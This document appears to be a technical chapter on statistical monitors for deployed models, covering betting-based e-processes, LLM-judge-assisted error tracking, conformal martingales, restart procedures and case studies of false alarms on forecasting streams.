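The basic scheme comes from Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Before deployment, the developer scores a labelled sample and computes an upper bound $U$ on the error rate. After deployment, the monitor keeps a running lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate since launch. The alarm goes off when

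$$L_t > U+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the rise that the operator tolerates.

A false alarm requires at least one of the bounds to be wrong, so if each has a 2.5% chance of failure, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The developer computes $U$ only once, so an ordinary fixed-sample bound is enough for it, while $L_t$ has to hold at all times.

Suppose the shop checked 1,000 answers before launch and found 50 contradictions, an observed rate of 5% with an exact binomial upper bound of 6.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound on the rate after launch passes 11.5%. If that rate is 20% from the first day, a bettor who uses the ideal stake for 20% triggers the alarm after about 120 answers, while one who spreads her money over all rates needs about 210.

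As with the stored toxicity answers, a small baseline sample makes the monitor likely to miss some increases. If the original rate was exactly 5%, the monitor will most likely never detect a rise to 11%. Labeling more answers before launch lets it detect smaller increases. With 500 contradictions in 10,000 answers, $U$ would be below 5.5%. An operator with an absolute limit, such as the shop's original 5%, doesn't need $U$.

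The blind spot is wider in one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations. The classifier separates two overlapping groups and makes more mistakes on the rarer one, which makes up 25% of the data before deployment. The error rate starts at 12.7% and rises as that group's share grows. The tolerance is five percentage points, and 1,000 labelled examples give an upper bound about 2.5 points above the observed rate. The rise becomes harmful when the group's share reaches 44%, but the monitor can't reliably detect it until the share is about 53%.

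They also ran tests on deliberately damaged images. A small network trained on clean handwritten digits received digits that were blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag. With a tolerance of ten points, only the shift consistently set off the alarm, although it looks the mildest of the three to a human. In a test on photographs with added fog, only the thickest fog did so. A monitor that reacted to visible changes in the images would have raised several unnecessary alarms.

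### Cheap labels, corrected by true ones

All of this assumes a true label for every output that the monitor uses. A second model, acting as a judge, can label outputs far more cheaply, but it makes mistakes of its own. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two sources. At each step the monitor receives $n$ outputs with true labels and $N$ without, and the judge labels all of them. The estimate of the current error rate is

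$$\hat R_t=\frac{\eta_t}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\ell_i-\eta_t\,\tilde\ell_i\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is an output's score according to the true label, $\tilde\ell$ is its score according to the judge, and $\eta_t$ sets how much weight the judge gets. The first sum runs over the outputs without true labels and the second over those with them.

Suppose the chatbot contradicts the policy in 5% of its answers, but the judge flags contradictions in 12%. With $\eta_t=1$, the first sum averages 0.12. The second sum measures the judge's error on the labelled answers and averages $0.05-0.12=-0.07$, so the two add up to 0.05. The judge's average cancels whatever its value, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the judge is biased or its bias changes from week to week.

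The cancellation works only if the labelled outputs are a random sample of the same stream and the monitor fixes $\eta_t$ before it sees the new data. If the shop's true labels come only from answers that customers complained about, the second sum measures the judge's bias on those answers, so the guarantee no longer holds.

A poor judge does make the monitor slower. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's, the best choice of $\eta_t$ multiplies the variance of the estimate by

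$$1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}$$

compared with using the true labels alone. With one labelled output for every 15 unlabelled ones, a correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance by 60%, and a correlation of 0.5 by only 23%. If the correlation is zero, the best $\eta_t$ is zero and the monitor ignores the judge. Zhang and colleagues estimate the best value from the last 60 steps.

The image and language-model tests used that ratio of 1 to 15. The question-answering test monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, and switched from step 200 to questions that a larger model had got wrong. The table gives the approximate number of steps to the alarm.

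| Replay | Judge | Average error passes the limit | Alarm, true labels only | Alarm, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with growing noise | a larger image classifier | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| The same, scored by squared error | the monitored classifier itself | – | 790 | 760 |
| Question answering | Qwen2-VL-7B | 280 | 530 | 500 |
| Question answering | GPT-4.1 | 280 | 530 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1 as judge, the monitor needed 450 true labels instead of 530, about 15% fewer. With Qwen2-VL-7B, it needed about 6% fewer. These reductions are small compared with what the variance formula predicts for a good judge, probably in part because the estimates can range from $-1$ to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. If the judge flags an answer that turns out to be fine, the second sum is $-1$ for that step, and a missed contradiction can raise the estimate to as much as 2. The monitor has to make smaller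 bets to allow for this wider range.

A rival method that uses no true labels never raised the alarm on the noisy photographs. Its assumptions about the errors of its stand-in scores are also very hard for an operator to check.

Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, five times the usual level. A stricter limit would have lengthened the delays. They don't report a measured false-alarm rate, so the only evidence on false alarms is the proof.

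### Choosing which outputs to label

A random sample spends most of its labels on answers that are obviously fine. The shop may prefer to check half of the answers about gift cards, which cause trouble, and only 5% of the rest. This is allowed if it sets the probability $q_i$ of checking answer $i$ before it knows the true label and then scores the answer as

$$\tilde\ell_i+\frac{A_i}{q_i}\,(\ell_i-\tilde\ell_i),$$

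where $A_i$ is 1 if the shop checks the answer and 0 otherwise. On average $A_i/q_i$ is 1, so the judge's score cancels again. As with rarely asked benchmark questions, small probabilities force small stakes. If the judge wrongly flags an answer that had a 5% chance of a check, and the shop happens to check it, the score is $1-20=-19$. A bettor who wants to survive that must keep her stake below about 1/19, although the ideal stake for telling 7% from 5% is 0.42.

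*CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to a fixed pool of test items. Its evaluator picks one item at a time, ideally with probability proportional to the size of the judge's error on that item. These errors aren't known in advance, so the evaluator uses signs of uncertainty in the models' outputs instead. Every remaining item keeps at least 40% of the probability it would have under uniform choice, so no correction factor exceeds 2.5.

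The experiments used three benchmarks and six model pairs, each with a small judge and a larger model under test. The table gives the median number of labels needed for an interval five percentage points wide.

| Benchmark | Items in pool | Standard betting | *CELEUS* without judge or selection | *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, mood of film reviews | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
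| AG News, topics of news items | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The headline saving of 54% to 62% compares the last column with standard betting. Unexpectedly, much of this saving also appears in the version with no judge and no selection. With under 7% of the pool labelled, that version scores a new item almost exactly as standard betting does, so the two should need similar numbers of labels. The standard betting baseline probably differs in some other way, such as its stakes. The judge and the selection together save 18%, 37% and 30%, which are safer figures to plan with.

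*CELEUS* also shows that careless reuse of labels can make an evaluator's error rate exceed its stated limit. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, uses the same labels to help group the test items and to compute its intervals. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, its intervals missed the true value at the moment of stopping in 16.1% of runs, above the stated limit of 5%. The intervals from *CELEUS* missed it in 2.1% of runs.

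A good selection rule is hard to find, though. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives no overall figure for the saving because no rule was best in every test case. Its predictions come from earlier models' records on the same 500 questions and help most when the new model resembles the old ones. Of the two ways of betting that the paper compares, the one based on likelihood ratios is hurt more by wrong predictions, and the one used for the shop is hurt more by rarely asked questions.

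An auditor looking for a weak spot needs no corrections, because she isn't estimating an average. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test the claim that accuracy is at least some threshold in every group that makes up 5% or more of the inputs. Under this null hypothesis, a bet on errors is fair in whichever group the auditor tries next. She may follow hunches and switch groups after every answer, but she must draw each case at random within a sufficiently large group. If she picks a prompt she knows will fail, the bet is no longer fair.

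Suppose the threshold is 83% and the auditor suspects that accuracy in one group is 60%. An error then multiplies her wealth by $0.40/0.17\approx2.35$ and a correct answer multiplies it by $0.60/0.83\approx0.72$. If she is right, her wealth reaches 20 after about 20 answers. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues found similar numbers when they planted a fault in answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. An auditor who knew where the fault lay needed 15 to 25 labels. Auditors who had to find it first needed more labels, but still did much better than sampling plans fixed in advance.

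They also ran the audit on a system that extracts facts about housing, drug use and similar matters from 81 clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but 58% in the worst of 28 categories. The automated auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on those where agreement was low.

The procedure can also pass a system once the auditor has used up a budget of cases without settling on a failing group. In the GPQA tests, the fixed sampling plans often passed systems with a planted fault. A pass therefore depends on how good the auditor is at finding faults.

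These three studies used collected test items, most of which already had labels that the program revealed on request. A monitor on live traffic can't return to earlier answers at will, so it has to decide whether to request a label for each answer as it comes in. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation* mentions earlier work by Zrnic and Candès on this version of the problem and points out a weakness: the interval for the whole question bank narrows slowly if the stream happens to start with many easy questions.

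### Why a running average reacts slowly

More labels can't cure a different kind of delay. Podkopaev and Ramdas's scheme, and the version with a judge, both track the average error rate since launch. After $G$ answers at the original rate, suppose the rate jumps by $d$. The average passes the tolerated rise $\varepsilon$ only after another

$$k=\frac{G\,\varepsilon}{d-\varepsilon}$$

answers. If the shop's chatbot gives 10,000 answers at 5% and then jumps to 20%, the average doesn't exceed 10% until 5,000 answers later. The alarm level of 11.5% takes about 7,650. On the first day of deployment, the same fault would have led to an alarm within about 210 answers.

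In Zhang and colleagues' question-answering test, the hard questions began at step 200, but the average passed the limit only at step 280, which implies that the error rate jumped by 3.5 times the tolerance. By the formula, if the same jump came after 2,000 good steps, the average would stay within the limit for another 800. The average also lags when performance declines gradually. In another of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the troublesome group's share of the data grows by ten percentage points after every 200 examples. The current error rate passes the tolerated level after 400 examples, but the average passes it only after about 945.

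During this time the monitor makes no mistake, because its null hypothesis is about the average error rate, which is still acceptable. That hypothesis is the wrong one for an operator who cares about the error rate for today's customers.

### Restarts

To monitor the current error rate, the monitor can test the claim that the expected error rate is at most 11.5% at every answer. A single bettor would still be slow to detect a rise, because she loses most of her money during the good period. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a solution that the statistician Gary Lorden published in 1971, which starts a new test, with a new bettor, at every observation and raises the alarm as soon as any test rejects.

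A program doesn't have to follow thousands of bettors separately. If each starts with 1 and all use the same stake, their total wealth is

$$M_t=(M_{t-1}+1)\times\text{payoff}_t .$$

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. With the ideal stake for a rate of 20%, a contradiction multiplies the total by 1.74 and a clean answer multiplies it by 0.90. Over a long run of clean answers, the total settles at about 9.4 instead of shrinking towards zero, so there is always money to bet when a fault begins.

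With endless new bettors, one will eventually reach the alarm level by chance, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is no longer 5% and may well be 100%. We can still bound how often false alarms happen. Under the null hypothesis the payoff averages at most 1, so the bettors' total wealth grows by at most 1 per answer on average. When the alarm is raised, the expected total is therefore at most the expected number of answers so far. Since the total must reach $A$ to raise the alarm, the average wait for a false alarm is at least $A$ answers. The same bound holds for Lorden's rule, because no single bettor can have more than all of them together.

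An alarm level of 20, which would suit a single bettor, guarantees an average of only 20 answers before a false alarm. The shop might instead set $A=10{,}000$. At 200,000 answers a year, it should then be prepared for up to about 20 false alarms a year. Over any stretch of 500 answers, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% if the running total starts at zero.

A team that still wants to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm can split one starting fortune among the bettors, with smaller shares for those who start later. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues do this with weights that add up to 1. The weighted sum of e-processes is again an e-process, so Ville's inequality still applies. The table compares the options when the error rate jumps to 20% after 10,000 good answers. It uses the ideal stake, ignores overshoot, and assumes the pre-launch bound of 6.5% is correct. The bettor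 who starts at answer $j$ gets a share of $6/(\pi^2j^2)$.

| Monitor | Limit on false alarms | Answers from fault to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Average since launch | 2.5% chance of ever raising one | more than 7,650 |
| New bettors with 1 each, alarm at 10,000 | one per 10,000 answers on average | at most about 310 |
| New bettors with shrinking shares, alarm at 40 | 2.5% chance of ever raising one | at most about 760 |

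The lifetime guarantee slightly more than doubles the delay here. The delay grows only logarithmically with the monitor's age, and would be about 1,060 after a million good answers. A shop that shuts the chatbot down at every alarm may accept the longer delay in exchange for the guarantee, but one that only asks an employee to read some transcripts would probably prefer to hear sooner.

In the audits by Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, restarts helped when the betting strategy estimated the failure rate from the data, because restarting could discard the losses made while the estimate was still poor. They made little difference when the assumed failure rate was fixed.

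### Many monitors at once

A team may run a separate monitor for every topic, language or step of an agent's work. If each of 20 monitors has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one grows as it did over 20 weekly tests, and even faster if the monitors' errors tend not to coincide. E-processes give the team several ways to limit false alarms across all the monitors.

An operator with one monitor per topic can average the wealth of all 20. If all 20 null hypotheses are true, the average is an e-process no matter how the monitors depend on one another, so raising an alarm when it reaches 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. If only one topic is faulty and the others have almost no wealth, that topic's wealth must reach about 400 for the average to reach 20. This takes about twice as long as it would take a monitor for that topic alone to reach 20, because $\log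 400$ is twice $\log 20$.

Multiplying the accounts detects a decline faster than averaging them when many topics get slightly worse together. Ten accounts that have each grown to 1.4 have an average of 1.4 but a product of almost 29. Multiplying is safe if the accounts are based on independent streams of answers, but it fails if two monitors score the same answers. For example, a bet that pays 2 or 0 with equal probability is fair because it pays 1 on average. Multiplying two copies of it gives 4 or 0, which averages 2, so the combined bet is no longer fair.

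An alarm from the average or the product shows that something is wrong, but not which topic is at fault. The team can name a topic once its own account reaches 400, which keeps the chance of ever naming a healthy topic to at most 5%. The average will have raised the alarm by then, because a single account of 400 is enough to bring it to the alarm threshold of 20.

A team with hundreds of monitors may accept a few mistaken flags if they are a small share of all flags. A rule called e-BH limits the expected share. For 20 monitors at the 5% level, it finds the largest $k$ for which $k$ accounts each hold at least $400/k$, and flags those accounts. A faulty topic flagged alone needs 400, while four flagged together need 100 each. Each mistaken flag makes up $1/k$ of the list and requires a healthy topic's account to hold at least $400/k$, so the mistaken share can't exceed the healthy topics'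 total wealth divided by 400. That total is at most 20 on average, so the expected share of mistaken flags is at most 5%. If the team decides when to read the list by looking at all the accounts, each bet must be fair given everything all the monitors have observed so far.

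## Monitors on real data streams

A team that can't name a tolerable error rate may still want an alarm when its data change. Its null hypothesis is then that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. As the example of the tutoring program showed, a single bettor who sees the scores themselves can never profit against this hypothesis. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by showing her only how each new score ranks among the earlier ones. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that her wealth can grow because of this loss of information.

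### Betting on ranks

The score, such as the size of a forecasting error, measures how strange an observation is. Suppose the monitor has 99 scores and the next one is higher than all but two of them. Its p-value is $(2+u)/100$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any rank, whatever their distribution, so the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. Successive p-values are also independent.

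The bettor can use the payoff $1/(2\sqrt p)$, which averages exactly 1 over a uniform $p$. A p-value of 0.025 multiplies her wealth by 3.2, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Three p-values of 0.025 in a row multiply her wealth by 32, enough for an alarm at $\alpha=0.05$. By Ville's inequality, the monitor raises an alarm on an exchangeable stream with probability at most 5%, however long it runs.

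A monitor that uses only ranks can miss a change completely. If a forecasting model that used to err equally in both directions starts to overestimate every time, by the same amounts as before, the distribution of its error sizes doesn't change, so their ranks stay uniform. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) proves that no conformal test martingale can detect a shift that leaves the distribution of its score unchanged. According to *Conformal Blindness* (2026), such shifts can occur even when the score uses full knowledge of the original distribution.

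### Adapting to harmless shifts

Conformal martingales also react to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis from patients' records. If the hospital starts to admit more young adults, whose risk is easier to predict, the model's errors get smaller. The ranks are then no longer uniform, so an ordinary conformal martingale raises an alarm even though the model's performance has improved.

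WATCH gives more weight to earlier patients who resemble the new ones. Suppose half of the earlier patients were under 40, but 80% of the new ones are. When WATCH computes the p-value, it weights each earlier score from a younger patient by $0.8/0.5=1.6$ and each one from an older patient by $0.2/0.5=0.4$. In practice, a classifier estimates the weights from the stream.

A second martingale, computed only from the inputs, triggers the reweighting. It also helps explain an alarm. If both martingales have grown, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to help. If only the main one has grown, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

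In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues replayed 3,000 records from a survey of medical spending and shifted the mix of people after the 500th. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while WATCH adapted and stayed below its alarm level on average over 200 repetitions. With photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes in brightness but did for the strongest one.

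They also compared detection times for harmful shifts with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitors, which track the error rate directly. The table gives the average number of observations from the shift to the alarm. The lifetime versions had a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the restarting versions had a target average of 20,000 observations before one.

| Data | WATCH, lifetime limit | Error-rate monitor, lifetime limit | WATCH, restarting | Error-rate monitor, restarting |
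|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is three to five times faster with the lifetime limit, but with restarts the advantage is small on one dataset and absent on another. Much of its advantage with the lifetime limit therefore probably comes from the slow running average, and less from the use of ranks.

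WATCH's guarantee against false alarms applies only while the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged and the estimated weights are correct. A badly estimated weight can therefore lead to an alarm that doesn't count as false, even if that relation hasn't changed. The theorem in the first four versions of the paper also lacked a condition that Prinster and colleagues have since added. It requires that a new observation depend only on which values came earlier, not on their order. They say that their experiments are unaffected, but the condition excludes the many real streams in which today's value depends mainly on yesterday's.

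### A monitor on five real streams

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested a conformal martingale on five public data series, one each for weather, electricity use and road traffic, and two for electricity transformers. They used three forecasting models with frozen weights, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5. A small adapter corrected the forecasts, and the martingale controlled how the adapter learned.

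The adapter was a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the right correction and how uncertain that estimate is. The greater the uncertainty, the more the filter changes the correction after each error. The score was the squared forecast error relative to the size the filter predicted. The monitor ranked each score among the last 250, raised an alarm when wealth reached 20, and then reset wealth to 1. After each alarm, the filter increased its uncertainty to adapt to the supposed change. A separate rule limited the effect of isolated extreme errors, except during the 50 steps after each alarm.

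Han and Qu tested three versions: the full system, one that ignored alarms except to suspend the rule for extreme errors, and one with a simpler adapter. They ran each version on every combination of five streams, three forecasting models and three random seeds, without artificially corrupting the data. At $\alpha=0.05$, all 135 runs raised at least one alarm. If the scores had been exchangeable and the textbook guarantee had applied, we would expect at most about seven runs to do so. The median first alarm came at step 460, and each run raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms.

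A programming error could have the same effect, so Han and Qu ran a null-calibration control, which tests the monitor on data known to satisfy its null hypothesis. They fed independent artificial scores through the same window, bets and resets. In each setting, at most one of 60 runs raised an alarm.

They then ran the entire system, including the adapter, on artificial series made of a smooth fixed pattern plus independent noise. Nothing drifted, yet each of the 60 runs raised between 33 and 42 alarms. The problem arose in the scores that the adapter produced, so testing the betting code alone would have missed it.

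Han and Qu limit their claims to this one configuration. The 135 runs are much weaker evidence than 135 separate streams would be, because they reuse the same five streams with different seeds and forecasting models. "Clean" means only that nobody corrupted the data, and the weather may well have changed. The sliding window and the resets depart from the textbook method, so this monitor had no proven error limit.

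### How alarms made the errors worse

In the weather series, the unmonitored filter had one short burst of large errors, at around step 18,536. The monitor was meant to protect against such events. During the bad spell just before the burst, it raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps. Each alarm adjusted the filter for rapid change, and the next alarm came before that adjustment had worn off. The alarms also kept the rule for extreme errors switched off, so the filter updated on the worst error as if it were ordinary.

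With TimesFM 2.5, the squared error at that step was about 115,500, compared with 9,800 without the monitor. With the other two forecasting models, the errors grew so large that all six runs had to stop.

Han and Qu replayed the event with one part of the response at a time. Most of the damage came from a step that multiplied the filter's uncertainty by four after each alarm. This step alone reproduced all six failures. A temporary boost to the expected rate of change caused none in nine runs. The failures also depended on an unrealistic feature of the replay, which revealed the true values for all 96 future steps as soon as the model made a forecast. When the values arrived 96 steps late, no run failed, but the monitored filter still ended with larger errors than the unmonitored one for every forecasting model.

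The full system also did badly on abrupt changes, which it was built to handle. On artificial data, it recovered more slowly than the plain filter with all three seeds, and its final error was about four times as large. The useful part was the limit on extreme errors. When artificial spikes were added to 5% of the labels in one transformer series, the plain filter's error rose by 332%. With the limit but no response to drift, it rose by only 15%. A simple fixed cutoff, without a martingale, did even better on the three series where spikes did the most harm.

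### Where the dependence comes from

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the false alarms in the artificial series without drift to the filter's estimate of the noise, which was still settling when monitoring began. As the estimate fell towards its true value, the scores rose slowly, so each new score tended to outrank the earlier ones. All eleven variants that learned the noise level online with the usual short warm-up raised alarms in all 60 runs, while the eight that held it fixed raised them in one to three. A longer warm-up also removed the alarms.

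On the real streams, however, all 45 runs still raised alarms even with the noise level fixed. One reason is that the forecasts overlap. Each covers the next 96 steps, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 true values that the monitor uses to score them. A single unusual value therefore affects 96 scores in a row. This makes high ranks cluster, and the wealth of a bettor who expects high ranks grows large during a cluster.

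Han and colleagues tested this effect separately, with a perfectly calibrated scorer and independent noise. Wealth reached 20 in two or three of 60 runs when each forecast had its own noise, and in 58 or 59 when consecutive forecasts shared their noise, as real ones do. Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee.

Overlap doesn't explain all of the alarms. The monitor still raised alarms on many real streams when it scored a single step of each forecast, and it raised them in all 45 runs on the errors of the frozen models with no adapter. Forecast errors in these series depend on one another even without an adapter.

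### Remedies that failed or helped only partly

The follow-up tried several other monitors, mostly by replaying scores saved from the earlier runs.

| Monitor of the adapted forecasts | Runs with an alarm on clean streams |
|---|---|
| Textbook conformal martingale, all past scores and no resets | 180 of 180 |
| WATCH | 180 of 180 |
| Restarting monitors, including Shiryaev–Roberts | 405 of 405 |
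| CUSUM, an older change detector, calibrated for dependent data | 144 of 180 |
| Conformal martingale using every 96th score | 11 of 45 |

WATCH's second martingale triggered the reweighting in all 180 runs, between steps 20 and 78. The main martingale had already raised an alarm in 141 of them. Reweighting didn't stop the main martingale's wealth from growing, because a change in the mix of inputs was not the main problem. On three of the five streams, the old and new inputs were so different that almost all the weight fell on one past observation. Han and colleagues chose the input features and the starting rule themselves, so another configuration of WATCH might do better.

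Using every 96th score reduced the alarms, but the monitor then almost never reacted within 96 steps when the researchers introduced a lasting shift. By then the adapter had adjusted to the shift, so its errors looked normal again. The frozen model's errors stayed 14 to 17 times their usual size. A restarting monitor that checked every 96th of these errors raised an alarm after the shift in 43 of 45 runs, compared with 8 of 45 over the same period without a shift. This is the most promising result in the paper, although the monitor still has no proven false-alarm rate because the errors are dependent.

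The team then had to decide what an alarm should trigger, even though the alarm couldn't distinguish temporarily corrupted labels from a real change in the world. Switching to the frozen model cut the error by a third when the labels were corrupted but made it almost seven times as large after a real change. Pausing the adapter's learning did less harm after a real change but didn't help with corrupted labels.

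The adapter also wasn't clearly worth protecting, because it did worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons when true values arrived with a realistic delay. Not all adapters fail this way. ORCA, a published alternative, improved on the frozen model for every series except weather.

### Betting on missed answers

The system in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) answers each question with a short list of candidate answers, and a miss is a list that omits the correct one. Before deployment, the operator labels some questions and computes an upper limit on the miss rate. The monitor then bets on misses as the shop's bettor did on contradictions, so its false-alarm guarantee requires the chance of a miss on each new question, given everything seen so far, to stay within the limit. The scores used to build the lists may change in any way that keeps that chance within the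 limit.

The operator may also replace the model, the documents or the scoring rule at any time, and the bettor's wealth carries over. The monitoring stays valid if the operator chooses the new configuration before drawing fresh labelled questions for it, counts every calibration attempt against one error budget, and fixes each limit and stake before the next question arrives. In a simulated swap to a smaller model, fresh calibration kept the miss rate at 8.9%, below the 10% target, while reusing the old model's calibration raised it to 15.4%.

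In simulations with a miss-rate limit of 10% and a false-alarm budget of 5%, Dubey and Huo's monitor raised an alarm in 2.1% of runs when the miss rate was exactly at the limit. They also changed the scores in three ways without changing any of the misses. Their monitor raised an alarm in 0.3% of runs under each change, while a conformal martingale did so in 14%, 96% and 97%. When the miss rate rose to 12.3%, their monitor detected the rise within 5,000 questions in 60% of runs, and the conformal martingale did so in 34%.

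They also replayed the scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on exam questions from MMLU-Pro. In some runs, the questions switched to a single subject after the first 500. A separate audit had rated the switch harmful in 210 runs, and all of these raised an alarm within 5,000 questions. None of the 222 runs with a harmless switch or no switch did.

This result is much cleaner than the one for the forecasting streams, but the test was also easier. The runs used streams simulated from stored scores, so they can't show how the monitor performs under the dependence found in live traffic. The monitor also needs the correct answer to every question it bets on, and a small calibration sample makes the limit loose. With 100 labelled questions and a target of 10%, the limit in the model swap was 17.5%.

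### A false null hypothesis, or the wrong one

When a monitor with a proven 5% limit on false alarms raises an alarm in every run, the theorem may be correct but its null hypothesis false for the data. Alternatively, the null hypothesis, whether true or false, may not be what the operator wants to know about.

The overlapping forecasts are a pure case of the first. The scorer was perfect and the noise never changed, so nothing had happened that would matter to an operator. But the scores were not exchangeable, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. Dubey and Huo's altered scores are an example of the second. The distribution did change, and the conformal martingale correctly detected it, but the users got lists with exactly the same misses.

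Both explanations probably apply to the real series, because weather forecast errors cluster in time and the weather changes with the seasons. Counting alarms can't separate the two effects, and neither makes the 135 alarms false in the theorem's sense. An operator would consider them false only if they expected an alarm to mean that the adapter needed intervention.

If dependence is the problem, the operator can space out the observations or choose a null hypothesis that permits dependence. No such correction will help a monitor that measures the wrong thing, which should be changed to score what matters, such as misses. The table lists the requirements of the main monitors discussed here.

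| Monitor | Condition for its false-alarm or error limit |
|---|---|
| Conformal test martingale | scores are exchangeable |
| WATCH | inputs may shift, but their relation to the answers is fixed and the weights are correct |
| CITE, for repeated answers | answers are independent draws from an unchanging model |
| The shop's bettor | expected score is within the limit at every step, given the past |
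| Dubey and Huo | the same for misses, plus correct calibration limits |
| Kurečka and colleagues | probabilities of the next state are within the permitted ranges at every step |
| Running-average intervals by Howard and colleagues | scores are bounded; dependence and drift are allowed |

Kurečka and colleagues stress that their monitors need neither exchangeability nor a process that stays the same over time. But limiting the expected score at every step is still demanding. In the overlapping forecasts, the score averages 96. After a score of 120, the next score shares 95 of its 96 terms, so its expected value is $120\times\tfrac{95}{96}+1=119.75$. A bettor testing the claim "at most 100 at every step" would rightly make money, although the long-run average is below 100. Overlap therefore remains a problem after switching from ranks to averages. An interval for the running average would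 allow for overlap, but neither study of the forecasting streams tested one.

### Cached replies, related requests and changing judges

Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models and recommends judging a guarantee over the whole stream of interactions instead of one prompt at a time. The provider, the users or the scoring can introduce dependence.

Some systems store a reply and reuse it when they receive the same prompt. Suppose an auditor asks CITE to certify a target answer that the model gives only 20% of the time. If the first reply matches the target and the next eight are stored copies, CITE issues a false certificate, because nine identical answers are enough. The chance of this is 20%, not 5%. For the shop, two copies of one contradiction would raise the wealth of a bettor with a stake of 5 from 1 to 33. Whether that alarm is false depends on the requirement.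 If the limit applies to what customers receive, each copy is another bad answer. If it applies to how often the model makes new mistakes, the monitor should score each stored reply only once.

Related requests can cause false alarms in a similar way. Suppose every customer asks five questions, and in 4% of conversations the chatbot misreads the situation and gets all five wrong. The average error rate is 4%, within the shop's limit. But with a stake of 5, a bad conversation multiplies the bettor's wealth by almost 6,300, and there is a 15% chance that one of the first four conversations is bad and triggers an alarm. Betting once per conversation, on the average score of its five answers, brings the false-alarm probability back below 5% if the conversations are independent. They may not be if a news story prompts many customers to ask the same question.

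A monitoring program can create the dependence itself. If a judge rates the last 20 messages after every new message, consecutive ratings share 19 messages, much as the forecasts shared 95 values. Rating separate blocks of 20 messages removes the overlap.

Changing the judge changes the scores even if the chatbot stays the same. If the old judge flagged 4% of answers and the new one flags 12%, the shop's bettor will soon raise an alarm. If the new judge is more lenient, she may miss a real decline. A conformal martingale that bets on both high and low ranks could detect either change, but it would not show whether the judge or the chatbot had changed. To find out, the shop can have both judges score the same stored answers. It can also treat the new judge as a new configuration, following Dubey and Huo, and set a new limit from newly labelled answers before relying on it.

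Before trusting an alarm, a team can check for most of these problems using a log from a period when the model, the judge and the documents stayed fixed. If the monitor raises alarms on many random shufflings of the saved scores, the betting code is faulty. If those alarms are rare but the monitor raises alarms when the whole system reruns on the shuffled inputs, something in the system is still learning, as the noise estimate was in the forecasting study. If alarms appear only in the original order, the cause is dependence between neighbouring requests or drift in what users ask.

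## What an early decision is worth

After every answer, the shop uses its interval to judge whether the requirement is met. The verdict is "met" if the whole interval is at or below 5%, "violated" if the whole interval is above 5%, and "undecided" otherwise. The shop still has to work out the value of acting on each verdict.

### Met, violated or undecided

If the verdict is "met", the shop can launch the chatbot or check its answers less often. If it is "violated", the shop can suspend the chatbot or have someone audit it. As long as the true rate is constant, the chance that either verdict is ever wrong is at most 5%. A "met" verdict in March followed by a "violated" verdict in June therefore suggests that the rate has changed.

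An "undecided" verdict means there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether the chatbot meets the limit, so it is not a mild form of "met". The verdict is undecided before the first answer and can stay undecided through a long run of clean answers. After 30 clean answers, the betting interval that spreads its bets across all rates still runs from 0% to 19%. The verdict may be undecided because the chatbot is close to the limit, or because the chatbot is bad and the monitor has checked too few of its answers.

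The end points of the interval can still help. With 28 contradictions in 400 answers, the interval ran from 3.3% to 12.5%. A shop that could tolerate a 12.5% contradiction rate for another week can keep the chatbot running while it collects more answers. A pharmacist probably couldn't, and would have someone read each answer before it goes out. It's best to choose the default before the data arrive, because an operator under pressure will be tempted to treat "undecided" as permission to carry on. ModelGuard's rule for suspicious traces is a cautious default of this kind.

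Some requirements can never get a final verdict. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) discusses monitors that output "true" or "false" only when no possible continuation of the run could change the verdict. Take the requirement that every request eventually gets a reply. A request that has waited an hour may still get a reply, and even if every request so far has received one, a later request may never get one. Earlier researchers found that such a monitor stays inconclusive forever for 43 of a set of 97 common requirements.

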